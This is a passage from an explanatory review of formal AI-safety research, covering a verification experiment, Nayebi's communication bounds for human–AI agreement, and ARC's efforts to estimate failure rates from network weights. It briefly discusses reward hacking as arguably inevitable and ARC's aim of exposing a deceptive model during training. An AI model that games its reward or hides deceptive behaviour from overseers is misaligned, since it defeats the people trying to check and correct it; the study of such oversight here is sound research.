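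Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden nodes, to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. A verifier that passes ranges through the network could certify boxes covering up to 49% of the square but not 64%, which Agarwal presents as confirmation of the theory. However, 32 nodes divide a plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear in each, so evaluating it at the regions' corners would quickly show whether the output ever falls below 0.5. The verifier's ranges may have been too loose, or the output may have fallen below 0.5 in places, since the network's measured accuracy was only 95%.

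The paper's practical advice holds despite these objections. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim specify which inputs it covers, how much error it allows and what it leaves out. A developer who reports 30,000 successful tests would then also have to report where the inputs came from.

### The cost of reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyses how much people and AI systems have to communicate to agree on what is good. It appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a peer-reviewed conference. The paper considers N agents and M tasks, where each task assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different information and exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates for every task differ by at most ε.

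According to the main lower bound in the paper's 2025 version, some tasks and starting beliefs require on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication, whatever method the agents use. The bound holds even for agents with unlimited computing power, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP or any similar assumption. In the proof, each agent holds a random number, and the task is to estimate a scaled sum of these numbers. Two agents can agree only if one learns the leading digits of the other's number, which takes about 9 bits for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

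Nayebi concludes from this that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". But the amount of communication required grows only in proportion to the number of tasks. If one person and one AI system had to agree on a million values at 9 bits each, they would exchange about a megabyte. The communication becomes impractical only if the number of values is astronomically large and learning about one value reveals nothing about the others. The proof uses unrelated tasks to ensure the second condition, but human values may have much more in common.

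The factor N² is also doubtful. The 2025 proof counts the communication for each pair of agents separately and adds it up, although one message can help many pairs. For 100 agents and one task, this gives about 44,000 bits, but the agents could pass a running total down a line and send the result back with fewer than 5,000.

Nayebi also argues that reward hacking is inevitable when there are many states, since a finite sample will miss rare states where the loss is high. A state that occurs once in a million draws is absent from a sample of 30,000 about 97% of the time. But the computationally limited agents in this analysis learn about a task only by evaluating it on particular states and sampling from one another's beliefs. A model that has learned a general rule can be right about states it has never seen, so the conclusion may not apply to it. The recommendation to concentrate oversight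 on safety-critical situations, instead of spreading it evenly, is sensible either way.

### Estimating failure rates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, is trying to use a network's weights to estimate how often it fails. This is a more modest goal than proving that it never fails. If a formula network has 100 variables and fails on only one input, an estimated failure rate of zero on random inputs would be almost exactly right, and making that estimate would not require solving the satisfiability problem.

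The four-clause formula shows how such an estimate might work. A random input makes the three-literal clause true with probability 7/8 and each two-literal clause true with probability 3/4. If the clauses were independent, the whole formula would be true about 37% of the time. But the two-literal clauses all concern x₁ and x₂, and only one of the four settings of those variables makes all three true, which lowers the estimate to about 22%. In that setting both variables are 0, so the three-literal clause depends only on x₃ and is true half the time. Allowing for this too gives the correct figure, 12.5%.

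ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduces the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC plans to track the structure that training adds to the network, use it to improve the estimate, and then train the model to lower its estimated rate of catastrophic failure. If this worked, it could expose a deceptive model during training.

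The clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output on Gaussian inputs without running it, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For a single ReLU node, the average has an exact formula. If the node's two weights are 3 and 4, its weighted sum follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Sampling would need about 85,000 inputs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01.

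In later layers, the nodes' weighted sums are correlated and no longer follow exact bell curves, so the algorithm passes a summary of their distribution from layer to layer. It contains the means, the covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher-order terms called *cumulants*, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width if the activation functions are polynomials and the target error is small enough.

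They also tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 nodes per layer. With two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code is often slower in running time.

The advantage was especially large for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding that threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. A sample of that size would include such an event only about 1% of the time.

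A network with random weights has not learned anything, so the result does not yet apply to models that people use. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and treats trained networks as the much harder next step. Training can make particular high-order relationships between nodes important, and the current algorithm would miss them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent. ARC has also reported progress on trained two-layer networks and launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random ones.

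Reading a model's weights can also fail in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code learns nothing they couldn't learn by running it. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, which is why ARC wants to monitor training from the start.

The programme also needs a mathematical description of the inputs a deployed model will receive, and a definition of failure precise enough to use in calculations. Defining failure amounts to writing down what the designers want, and the overview describes it as the most neglected part of ARC's work.
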